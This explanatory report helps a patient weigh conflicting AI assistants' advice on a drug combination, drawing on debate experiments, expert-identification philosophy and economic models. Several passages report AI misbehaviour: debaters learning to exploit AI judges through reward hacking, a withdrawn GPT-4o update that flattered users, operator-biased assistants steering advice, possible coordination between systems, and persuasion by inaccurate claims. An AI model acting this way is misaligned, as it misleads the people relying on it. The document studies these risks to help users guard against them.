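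In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. For one unsuccessful pairing, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. This explanation of why some pairings succeeded is tentative because there were only five.

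Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor harmed. On the programming problems, a second system that argued for its own answer without criticizing the first was not an adequate substitute for the critic. If these results carry over to people, the patient will gain more by asking one assistant to find the most serious mistake in another's answer than by reading two separate recommendations or a long exchange.

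### When the better debater defends the wrong answer

Persuasive systems seem to have opposite effects on judges' accuracy in consultancy and in debate. Recchia and colleagues report that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges became more accurate as debaters got stronger, probably because both sides improved together and neither could win on skill alone.

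Two commercial assistants may not be equally persuasive. Suppose defending the right answer multiplies an assistant's odds of winning by 1.5, and being more persuasive multiplies them by 2. If the more persuasive assistant is right, it wins with odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. If it is wrong, the right answer wins with odds of 1.5 to 2, or only 43% of the time.

The patient can reduce this problem by holding a second debate in which the assistants swap sides. In the example, the same answer wins both debates 46% of the time, and it is right in 69% of those cases. These figures are the same whichever assistant is more persuasive. If the same assistant wins both debates, she learns only which assistant is more persuasive. The calculation assumes that she judges the second debate independently of the first, which is difficult if she remembers the first.

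Training could make persuasion a bigger problem, because a system can learn to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when systems learn from an AI judge's verdicts, debate training reduces reward hacking, or earning high scores without doing the task well, compared with standard training on AI feedback. But the paper warns that, with current models, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict what they can do. Tighter restrictions, such as word limits, leave an honest debater less room to explain a complicated truth.

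### Setting up a debate between real assistants

The patient's assistants already disagree, so she can let each defend the answer it gave. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also starts from models' own answers. It compares a debate between fixed sides with having the models try to work out together who is right. Someone who wants the right answer rather than a winner should let an assistant concede a point.

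No experiment has tested a full procedure for this situation, but the evidence supports the following steps:

1. She writes down her own answer and how likely she thinks it is, so that she can tell later whether the debate changed her mind.
2. She gives one assistant that said yes and the one that said no the same facts and asks each for its strongest reason in 100 words or fewer, with an exact quotation from a named source. She collects both statements before showing either assistant the other's, because judges can favour whoever speaks second.
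3. She shows each assistant the other's statement and asks for its most serious mistake, and for a fact she could look up that would settle the dispute.
4. She looks up that fact in the medicine's leaflet or another source that neither assistant wrote. If she can't check it, she asks the assistants to break the disputed point into smaller claims.

Suppose one assistant tells a patient that one of her medicines raises the level of the other, and a second assistant replies that this matters only above a certain dose. The patient now has to check one number in the leaflet, which she can do without understanding how either medicine works.

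Looking for contradictions can also help. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer after the system had first given a wrong one. In 40 of these, people had drawn out contradictory statements, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Finding no contradictions is only weak evidence that an answer is right, though. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater loses if it drops its argument for a new one, but an ordinary assistant may do this because it has noticed an honest mistake, so the patient should ask what changed its answer. She should also be wary of a long chain of steps that must all be true, especially if the assistant can't support the doubtful ones separately.

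A judge doesn't have to choose a winner if the debate ends with a point she can't check. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities, so they could remain unsure after a confusing debate. The paper also suggests a stricter rule, under which judges decide only when one side has given positive proof.

An impression of who argued better deserves limited weight. If two equally accurate assistants contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, the patient has a 50% chance of choosing correctly from their answers alone. Judging their debate raises that to 60% if her verdicts are right 60% of the time. But if two assistants say yes and one says no, and each is independent and right 70% of the time, the odds are 2.33 to 1 for yes. If she then decides that the assistant that said no won the debate, the same 60% accuracy lowers the odds to 2.33 / 1.5 = 1.56, or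 a 61% chance of yes, so the majority is still more likely to be right. A clear warning in the leaflet should shift her estimate much more, because it doesn't depend on how well either assistant argued.

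## How can users choose between answers they cannot check?

A leaflet helps the patient only if it contains the disputed fact in words she can understand. When she has no such document, or can't tell which fact matters, she can instead try to judge which assistant is more likely to know the answer.

### The novice/two-expert problem

Goldman named this situation the novice/two-expert problem. A layperson hears two self-described experts contradict each other. She has no opinions about the subject, or none that she trusts, so she can't check their claims against her own beliefs. Goldman asked whether she can still have good reason to believe one of them without becoming an expert herself.

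The philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople rely on experts blindly. Goldman thought this too pessimistic and compared the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. The patient can similarly check whether an assistant had the information it needed, for example whether it could search the web and whether she had told it about her weak kidneys.

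Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

Agreement among AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share so many errors. Interests matter for AI systems as they do for people. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The other three kinds of evidence change more when the experts are AI systems.

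### Arguments, credentials and records of AI systems

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can judge whether it is true. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, so a novice can rarely follow it to its conclusion. But she may notice that one expert rebuts every point the other makes, while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman regards this as a fallible sign of greater expertise. He trusts quick, smooth replies less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

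A smooth reply from an AI system is almost worthless as a sign of accuracy, since any system can answer any objection at once in tidy prose. In an early test by Peskoff and Stewart (2023), ten experts assessed two language models' answers to 100 expert-written questions. The answers were consistently coherent and concise, but their accuracy was mixed. Models have improved a great deal since, but the two contradictory, highly rated answers about HTTPS came from a newer one.

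Readers may still prefer a language model's advice. In two experiments by Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), laypeople were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer. In a third, participants could tell the two apart more often than chance, so the preference probably doesn't depend on mistaking one for the other. Participants' willingness to act on advice doesn't show which advice was correct.

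The patient can still check whether a reply deals with the objection. Suppose one assistant warns that a medicine builds up in people with weak kidneys, and another replies that doctors often prescribe the two medicines together. She can see without knowing any pharmacology that the second assistant hasn't addressed the warning. She can also ask follow-up questions. An interviewee from the legal field in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) complained that risk scores for reoffending replace expert testimony, although nobody can cross-examine a score. An assistant can answer questions, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its recommendation.

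Credentials let people rely on the judgment of those who know the field. American courts use such judgments to decide which scientific testimony to admit. From 1923 they asked whether specialists generally accepted a method, and since 1993 they have also considered peer review and other criteria. The nearest thing to a credential for an AI model is its benchmark score. But Yang and Wang found that two models with similar scores can disagree on many questions, and the scores can't show which model is right on a particular question.

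*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) claims that there is no credible independent infrastructure for measuring how well AI systems perform on high-stakes topics. Companies can't credibly grade themselves, and regulators rarely have the specialist knowledge to design the tests. The paper proposes turning experts' reasoning into written standards for AI judges to apply. According to the paper, judges calibrated this way matched the consensus of human experts on news reporting when assessing the quality of cited sources and the neutrality of answers. This is some evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that the judges could assess advice about medicines.

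Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that novices can't check now may become checkable later. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. Someone who makes many such predictions correctly must have a method that other people lack, especially if each question had so many possible answers that guessing would rarely have worked.

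An AI model's track record applies only to the version that earned it. When the company replaces the model, that record is only indirect evidence about the new version. Goldman allows trust in proven experts to extend to the people they train, and a model's successor may deserve some trust for the same reason. But users should test the new version before relying on it for anything important.

Outcomes are also weaker evidence of good advice than they seem. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a customer's brake pads. If the new pads work, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Likewise, a patient who follows a warning against a drug combination and stays well can't tell whether the warning was necessary. If the combination harms one person in 50, a patient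 who ignores the warning will probably stay well even though it was right.

### Do novices need expertise to find an expert?

Levy's main argument is that using any of the five kinds of evidence requires expertise that novices lack. To discount agreement that isn't independent, a novice has to know how much a field's specialists ought to rely on one another, and this differs even between branches of one discipline. If she turns to third parties, she has to decide which to trust. Each side can accuse the other of bias, as when climate sceptics point out that climate scientists depend on research grants.

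Even the facts needed to judge a track record may be in dispute. Some studies have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, while other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. A novice would have to settle this disagreement before scoring economists' predictions about how recessions affect health.

Levy compares the novice's position to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgment on questions in another. Trespassers are usually less reliable than the specialists they contradict, and a novice has even less training. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley later say that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognized, but only for people with a refined sense of how and to whom they should defer. The novice lacks that sense. According to Martire,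 Neal and colleagues, in *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, laypeople at trials struggle when judging experts because of gaps in their knowledge, poor explanations of experts' methods and the constraints of legal procedure.

Levy accepts that people use these kinds of evidence, often sensibly, but argues that the evidence only extends trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university comes to trust the researchers it employs, but a person who starts by trusting an unreliable institution can check credentials just as carefully and end up with the wrong expert.

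The best reply drops much of Goldman's list. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Grundmann gives little weight to skill in argument, which a quack can have too, and points out that track records help only in fields that make predictions laypeople can check. He proposes instead that laypeople first treat working scientists as experts in a minimal sense, because science at its best selects people through training, open competition and critical scrutiny. They should then follow the view that most of the relevant scientists share, unless they learn that the field has broken those standards, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko by shutting out dissent.

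This deals with the occasional eminent dissenter, since the second step follows the majority. It doesn't persuade someone who thinks the whole institution is corrupt, so Levy's point still holds for people who start out trusting the wrong sources. But his argument is strongest for long public disputes in which someone has worked to make false experts look real. Evidence that could easily settle such a dispute would have ended it already. As Levy puts it, "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now." The patient's conflict is only a few minutes old, and a quick check she hasn't yet tried could well resolve it.

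No community of AI systems fills the role that Grundmann gives to science, because developers compete for customers and their models' judgments aren't independent. The two-step test therefore still depends on human institutions. The patient can ask each assistant which official guidance covers her question and where to read it, rather than which assistant is the expert. This extends her trust in a medicines regulator to whichever assistant reports its guidance correctly, as Levy would expect, and it works if the regulator deserves that trust.

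Levy concludes that society should make the signs of reliability more dependable instead of training novices to interpret them. He compares this to the growth of trade associations and stock exchanges, which helped strangers do business. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal for AI in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They want trust to rest on demonstrated competence, falsifiability and intellectually honest behaviour, and they want technical systems to record where information came from. Their framework is a set of aims that still needs testing. They all work at Google, which sells AI systems.

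### When everyone can see the track records

Suppose that every expert's record were complete, accurate and public. Huang, in *Track Records*, shows with a computer simulation that the best experts could still be hard to find. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her probabilities for six possible answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Her new belief is

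(1 − c) × average belief of the colleagues she consults + c × belief based on her own toss,

where c, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her own evidence. Some scientists interpret their tosses more accurately than others. Each consults the colleagues with the best records, from the top 5% for the choosiest to the top half for the most open-minded. The records show how well everyone has predicted the tosses so far. A prediction scores 1 minus the square of its error, so a forecast of 30% heads scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads.

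Huang averaged the results of 600 runs. When the scientists ranked each other but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses, the highly ranked scientists were increasingly the accurate ones. When they also learned from the top-ranked scientists, average accuracy fell and high rank became a much weaker sign of accuracy.

In the early rounds, some scientists rank high by luck, and the others adopt their errors. Soon everyone believes nearly the same thing, and nobody can use the records to tell better scientists from worse ones. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist estimates the chance of heads at 70% while another estimates 72%. It would take about 8,400 tosses for the expected gap between their average scores to reach twice its typical random variation.

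The most helpful change was having the scientists ignore each other for the first 50 rounds, after which learning from the best records greatly improved their accuracy. Having half of them choose whom to consult at random helped less. Huang also discusses a more optimistic model, by Bruner and Holman, in which people slowly learn whom to consult and end up relying on the most accurate.

These simulated scientists learn from each other as well as judge each other, whereas the patient only judges. The model still matters to her because AI systems also learn from shared sources, and sometimes from each other's output, so their records may become too similar for her to tell which one is best. She should test each assistant before it sees the others' answers, and she shouldn't drop one after a single early mistake.

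### Checks that need no expertise

A user can apply Goldman's distinction to a single answer by looking for exoteric claims in it, meaning claims the user can check without being an expert. Most of the checks below are better at exposing a bad answer than at confirming a good one.

The simplest way is to verify one checkable part of each answer, such as the maximum dose it gives for a medicine. An assistant that gets a plain fact wrong is more likely to have the conclusion wrong too. Suppose the detail is right in 95% of answers whose conclusion is right and in 70% of answers whose conclusion is wrong. A correct detail multiplies the odds that the conclusion is right by only 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36, while an incorrect one divides them by 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. The check fails if the detail has nothing to do with the disputed point, or is so well known that every assistant gets it right. It is also safer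 to look up the fact first and then compare the answers with it. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study started from GPT-4's answers and were no more accurate than GPT-4 after doing their research.

Users can catch several kinds of error by opening the cited sources. The page may not exist, it may not support the claim, or it may concern healthy adults when the patient has weak kidneys. Users learn much less from merely seeing that an answer has citations. Pu and colleagues found that repeated answers can cite mostly different pages and still give similar advice. Either the pages contained much the same information, or the advice depended little on which pages the model cited. In both cases, a longer list of citations doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. Opening the sources can still mislead users when the quotation is genuine but the page is unreliable, or when the assistant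 has left out a better source that contradicts the cited one.

If the answers seem to rest on different facts, the user can ask each assistant what single fact would change its recommendation. This may turn a question the user can't check ("Is this combination safe?") into one they can ("Does the leaflet give a lower dose for people with weak kidneys?"). Narrower questions also helped people in Recchia and colleagues' conversations. The method doesn't work if the assistants have overlooked the fact that matters, or if they agree on the facts but disagree about which risks are worth taking.

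The user can also show each assistant the other's answer and see whether either changes its answer. Suppose two equally accurate assistants contradict each other on a yes-or-no question. As in an earlier example, a wrong assistant has a 30% chance of switching and a right one has a 10% chance. The table gives the possible results.

| What happens | How often | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
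| Only the wrong assistant switches | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% | Both now give the right answer |
| Only the right assistant switches | 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% | Both now give the wrong answer |
| Neither switches, or both do | 66% | Nothing |

If exactly one assistant switches, the answer they now share is right in 27 / 34 = 79% of cases. If she picks at random in all other cases, she will be right 60% of the time. Ferreira and colleagues' results support the assumption that wrong answers change more often, but a switch is not evidence if the assistant is as likely to switch when it is right as when it is wrong. She should therefore count a switch only if the assistant names a fact or a mistake that she can check.

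The wording of a question can create a conflict between answers or hide one. An assistant may agree with a leading question such as "These are fine together, aren't they?" The patient can ask the question neutrally in a fresh conversation, then ask it in reverse, as "Is there any reason not to take these together?" If the advice changes with the wording, it wasn't a firm judgment. She learns less if the advice stays the same, since a model can repeat a wrong answer however she phrases the question, as Gemma 2 often did. A harder test is to change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether her kidneys are healthy or failing. If the advice is identical in both cases, the assistant may be ignoring her kidneys, unless they make no difference to these medicines.

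### Asking questions with known answers

Few users know an assistant's track record, but they can create a small one. The patient already has reliable answers to some questions about medicines, from her pharmacist and from the leaflets for her other medicines. She can ask each assistant five of these questions.

Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be good (90% of its answers are right) or mediocre (60% are right). Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is good by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Each mistake divides those odds by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, so one mistake outweighs three correct answers.

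| Score out of five | Chance that the assistant is good | Expected accuracy on the next question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 87% |
| 4 | 56% | 77% |
| 3 | 17% | 65% |

Before the test, she would expect each assistant to be right 75% of the time. If she started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the medicines are safe together, and the assistants' errors were independent, two yeses and a no would raise that chance to 75%. If the two that said yes then score 3 on the test and the one that said no scores 5, the chance falls to about 35%.

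A test of five questions can mislead her, since a good assistant scores 3 or less about 8% of the time and a mediocre one scores 5 about as often. A score of 4 barely helps her distinguish between them. Choosing the right kind of question is a larger problem. Every assistant will probably know that people shouldn't mix alcohol with sleeping pills, so its answer wouldn't show whether it knows about a rarer interaction. The questions should be as hard as the disputed one and come from the same field. Results can carry over to neighbouring topics, as they did between areas of Colombian law, but good answers about law are no reason to trust a system on medicines.

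### Tone, length and stated confidence

A longer answer is more likely to contain an error, even though it looks more thorough. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has only about a 60% chance of being entirely right. The extra detail is useful if the user checks some of it. Otherwise, she can ask every assistant for a recommendation, one reason and one source in the same short format, so that length and polish don't influence her choice.

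Stated confidence is a weak guide when it is high for most answers, as it was in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Comparing a confidence rating of 9 with one of 10 will seldom show which answer is right.

When two systems disagree, a user can't take either one's stated confidence at face value, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose two systems independently answer yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence, and each is right 90% of the time. They will contradict each other in 18% of cases, and in those cases each is right only half the time.

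Low confidence is more useful. The models in *Beyond Benchmarks* disagreed much more when at least one of them was unsure. This doesn't show that unsure models make more mistakes, but it suggests that an answer deserves a closer look when a system that usually reports a confidence of 9 reports a 6. The test with known answers can show whether a particular assistant reports lower confidence when it is wrong. If it reports the same high confidence for its mistakes as for its correct answers, the patient can ignore its confidence ratings.

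### Applying the checks to the three assistants

Two of the patient's three assistants have answered yes and one has answered no. She starts a new conversation with each and provides the names and doses of both medicines and her latest kidney test result. She asks in neutral terms whether and how she should take the medicines, and which single fact and source the recommendation depends on. Each assistant gives the same answer as before.

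The two assistants that say yes cite the same health website. The one that says no cites the second medicine's leaflet and explains that in people with weak kidneys, the second medicine can build up when taken with the first. She opens both sources. The website gives a general description of the first medicine and never mentions the second. The leaflet contains the warning in its section on kidney disease.

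The two yeses came from the same page, so they now count as one at most. The no came from the leaflet, so it adds no further evidence. Suppose that she began with a 50% belief that the combination was safe, that a yes still multiplies the odds of safety by 2.33, and that a warning like the leaflet's is ten times as likely to appear if the combination is dangerous for her as if it is safe. The odds that it is safe are then 2.33 / 10 = 0.23, a probability of about 19%. Since the website doesn't discuss the combination, even this is probably too high.

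She shows the warning to the two assistants that said yes. One changes its answer and correctly says that her kidney result is below the limit in the leaflet. The other replies that the warning matters only at high doses, but it can't name a source. She can take the leaflet and her kidney result to her pharmacist and ask whether the warning applies at her dose, rather than decide which assistant sounds more knowledgeable.

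## What changes when a system gains from being believed?

In her checks so far, the patient has treated wrong answers as mistakes. An answer can also be wrong because someone gains when she believes it, and a test with known answers may not reveal that. A pharmacy's AI assistant could answer five questions about medicines correctly and still mislead her on a sixth, where the true answer would cost the pharmacy a sale. If she tests the assistant, she should include some questions like the sixth.

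### Mistakes and interests

A system's incentives can bias its advice in different ways. A seller's shopping agent favours what the seller stocks. An assistant trained on users' approval tends to tell people what they hope to hear. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. A system rewarded for winning arguments will defend whichever side it is given, so a forceful argument from it is weak evidence that its side is right.

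The earlier examples treated a yes and a no from the same assistant as equally strong evidence, but they differ in strength when the assistant favours one answer. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant says yes to 95% of safe combinations and to 60% of dangerous ones. Its yes multiplies the odds that a combination is safe by only 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.58, while its no divides them by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. If the patient starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the combination is safe, a yes raises that to 61% and a no lowers it to 11%. She should pay most attention when an assistant advises against the interest of whoever runs it. A single accuracy figure, here about 68%, doesn't show this difference between a yes and a no.

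Shared interests also produce correlated errors. Two rival pharmacies' assistants could run on unrelated models and still both approve the same dangerous combination of medicines. Assistants that tend to agree with users will also lean toward approving it once the patient says she would like to take both medicines, which is another reason to ask in neutral terms.

### Opposed advisers who can show evidence

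If one adviser leans towards yes, it seems natural to consult another that leans towards no. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether this competition brings out all the relevant facts when the advisers' information is verifiable. In the simplest version, an adviser can hide a document but can't forge one.

Suppose there are five studies of the patient's two medicines. Two found the combination safe and three found harm. Each favourable study doubles the odds of safety and each unfavourable one halves them, so someone who started at 50% and read all five would end at odds of 4 to 8, or a 33% chance that the combination is safe. The pharmacy's assistant shows only the two favourable studies. The insurer's assistant, whose operator would rather not pay for the second medicine, shows only the three unfavourable ones. A trusting patient believes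 what she sees without considering what might be missing. A sceptical patient knows that there are five studies and that each company has all of them.

| Who advises her | Trusting patient's belief in safety | Sceptical patient's belief in safety |
|---|---|---|
| One pharmacy | 80% | 33% |
| Two pharmacies | 80% | 33% |
| A pharmacy and an insurer | 33% | 33% |

The sceptical patient doesn't need a second adviser, because she knows the pharmacy would have shown the other three studies if they had helped its case, and so infers that they didn't. The trusting patient gets the right answer only if her advisers have opposing interests, because then each will show any study the other would hide.

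These results match Milgrom and Roberts's general findings. A sophisticated decision maker who knows which facts matter and what the advisers want may not need competition. Competition isn't enough in general for an unsophisticated decision maker, but it can work if the advisers' interests are opposed enough, or if she is trying to serve the advisers' welfare, as a mediator might. In other settings, she needs both competition and scepticism.

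The interests have to be opposed on every fact that matters. If a sixth study found that an expensive clinic treatment works better than either medicine, showing it would lose the pharmacy a sale and leave the insurer with a larger bill. Neither would mention the study, and the trusting patient would never learn about it.

The patient can act more like the sceptic by asking each assistant for the strongest evidence against its own recommendation and asking whether anyone has tested the combination in people with weak kidneys. A vague reply from a company that should know is a bad sign. She still has to open the documents, because the argument assumes that studies can't be invented, and AI systems can invent them.

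### Claims that nobody can check

Much advice comes without evidence the listener can verify. Economists call such advice cheap talk, since a false statement carries no direct penalty for the adviser. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a biased adviser can still convey some information, but only roughly.

Suppose a patient's best daily dose of a medicine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 mg. The manufacturer knows the best dose, but it earns more from larger doses and would like her to take 10 mg too much. If she followed the figure from its assistant exactly, the company would have the assistant add 10 mg. If she subtracted 10 mg to correct for this, the company would have it add 20 mg, so she can't trust any exact figure it gives.

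The assistant can still credibly tell her whether the best dose is above or below 30 mg. She would then take the middle of the range, 15 mg for "below" or 65 mg for "above". If the best dose is exactly 30 mg, the company would like her to take 40 mg, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the best dose is lower or higher than 30 mg, the honest message suits the company better, so it has no reason to lie. However, a patient who needs 35 mg ends up taking 65. With a bias this large, the assistant could not credibly divide the doses into more than two categories.

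Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, asked whether it helps to consult a second expert after the first. They found that consulting both is never better than consulting one if the experts are biased in the same direction, but always better if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, a single statement from each can't reveal everything they know. Full disclosure becomes possible when they can also rebut each other.

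Opposed interests therefore help with or without verifiable evidence. Even a trusting patient could get the whole truth from two opposed advisers if they have documents to show her, but without documents she has to know how each adviser is biased and work out what it would have said if the facts had been different. In the model, a second expert with the same bias is useless because the experts already know the right answer. But a second pharmacy's assistant could still catch an honest mistake by the first.

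Honest advice is easier to get when a decision has several parts. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that full disclosure is then usually possible with more than one adviser, however large the conflict of interest. In the simplest case, a patient needs advice on the dose and duration of a treatment. If one company gains only from a higher dose and another only from a longer course, she can ask the first about duration and the second about dose. She can apply the same idea to her assistants. The pharmacy's assistant has a reason to recommend buying both medicines, but probably none to misstate how many hours apart to take them.

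### Competition between misaligned systems

The classical models mostly have one or two advisers and a few messages. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) extend them to long conversations with any number of AI systems. They call a system aligned if it pursues the user's interests, and they ask whether a user can do as well with several misaligned systems as with one perfectly aligned system.

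Their main assumption concerns the systems as a group. Let U₁, U₂ and so on measure how good an outcome is for each provider. The user's own benefit must be close to a weighted combination of these,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c,

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. The largest gap between this sum and the user's benefit, over all possible outcomes, is the alignment error ε.

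Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults assistants from competing drug companies. Each company values the patient's health but also gets a bonus b when the doctor prescribes its drug. With three companies and exactly one prescription, their interests average to the patient's benefit plus b / 3, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The biases cancel and ε is zero, even though no company is aligned with the patient.

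The theorem covers every Nash equilibrium, where no company could do better by changing only its own assistant. At any such equilibrium, the user's expected benefit is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. In the proof, one company switches to the assistant that would be best for the user. She would then act on what she learned from it, and the outcome would be the same whichever company had switched. Since no company gains by switching, the weighted average of the companies' benefits can't be higher after the switch than before. That average nearly equals the user's benefit, so her benefit can't be much higher after the switch either.

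The bonuses cancel only if the doctor always prescribes a drug, because no company gains when the doctor prescribes nothing. If prescribing nothing may be the best choice, the companies' average interest is b / 3 too high for every drug and correct for prescribing nothing. The best constant is halfway between these two errors, so ε is b / 6, and the theorem limits the patient's loss to b / 3. With ten companies, the limit would be b / 10. But if the companies also shared an interest in selling more drugs of any kind, adding companies wouldn't remove that part of the bias.

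This version of the theorem requires that an aligned assistant could lead the user to her best action. Collina and colleagues also prove two other versions. In one, the user tries all the assistants and then uses only the best, and the same 2ε limit holds without that requirement. Providers in that version care only about what the user does, not whether she picks their assistant, which fits a drug company better than a company that sells subscriptions.

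In the other version, the user honestly reports her estimates and tends to choose better options, but not always the best one. This version adds error terms that shrink only in very long conversations. With two options, it takes about 60 trillion rounds to guarantee, with 90% probability, that the user's estimation error is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

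Most of the experiments test the assumption, not the competition. In one, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt that represented the user, then under 100 variations of that prompt that represented misaligned systems. The best weighted combination of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single variation. When the target was people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71–75%. A plain average did worse than the best single system on films, so the result depends on good weights, which the researchers fitted to answers they already knew. The theorem doesn't require the user to find these weights because it relies on the companies' incentives instead.

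Similarly, a weighted combination of nine language models' answers to opinion surveys matched individual human respondents better than any single model's answers did.

Collina and colleagues tested the competition itself only in small simulated games, with up to six systems that each sent one message. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases she gained significantly when a second system joined the first. But adding competitors doesn't improve quality in every market model. In *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026), buyers see only a noisy signal of each product's quality, and adding sellers makes a buyer more willing to accept an offer without changing quality.

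The theorem also assumes that each provider acts alone. It doesn't cover companies that agree to keep quiet about the same risk, or AI systems that coordinate their answers, and a user who sees the systems agree would have no obvious way to detect either. It also doesn't cover users who draw the wrong conclusions from what the systems tell them.

### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how people respond to a system with a goal. In three of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to increase their agreement, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included four world debating champions and could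 win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best crowd workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 13.9 points |

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human message length and reply speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

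Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and they made people feel just as well informed. Whether people thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (correlation 0.05). This is a serious problem for theories that assume listeners weigh each adviser's statements correctly.

The fourth experiment is closer to selling. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a professional fundraiser or to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to persuade them with facts about what donations achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which chatbots persuaded people to buy things. An operator's instructions can change what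 people do with their money, but these experiments don't measure how often commercial assistants are given such instructions.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for the patient, who may act on the advice the same day.

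Each conversation had only one persuader, so the experiments don't show what happens when two AI systems argue opposite sides. The policy questions also had no correct answers, and a persuasive system may be persuading people of something true. Still, a long answer full of facts has an advantage over a short one, regardless of which is more accurate. The 100-word limit suggested earlier for a debate between assistants should reduce that advantage.

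Giving each side an AI system wouldn't remove every imbalance. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could still give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If the pharmacy's assistant and the insurer's ran on the same model, a reluctance built into that model would affect both.

### Paying for honest answers

If listeners can't filter out false claims, an institution can try to reward honesty. For an AI system, the reward could be part of its training or a fee paid to the company that runs it.

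When the outcome becomes known, the institution can use a proper scoring rule, which gives an adviser the highest expected payment for stating the probability it actually believes. The Brier score from the section on weighting answers is the basis of one such rule. A hospital could pay

$10 × [1 − (stated probability − outcome)²],

where the outcome is 1 if a treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. If an adviser believes p and states q, the expected value of the squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. An adviser that believes 70% expects $7.90 for saying so, $7.50 for saying 50% and $7.00 for saying 100%.

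A similar rule can reward exaggeration. If the hospital didn't square the error, the same adviser would expect $5.80 for an honest 70% and $7.00 for claiming certainty. A prize for the best forecast has the same flaw. If two advisers both believe 70% and one states 71%, the one who states 71% wins whenever the treatment works, which is 70% of the time. The other then has a reason to state 72%.

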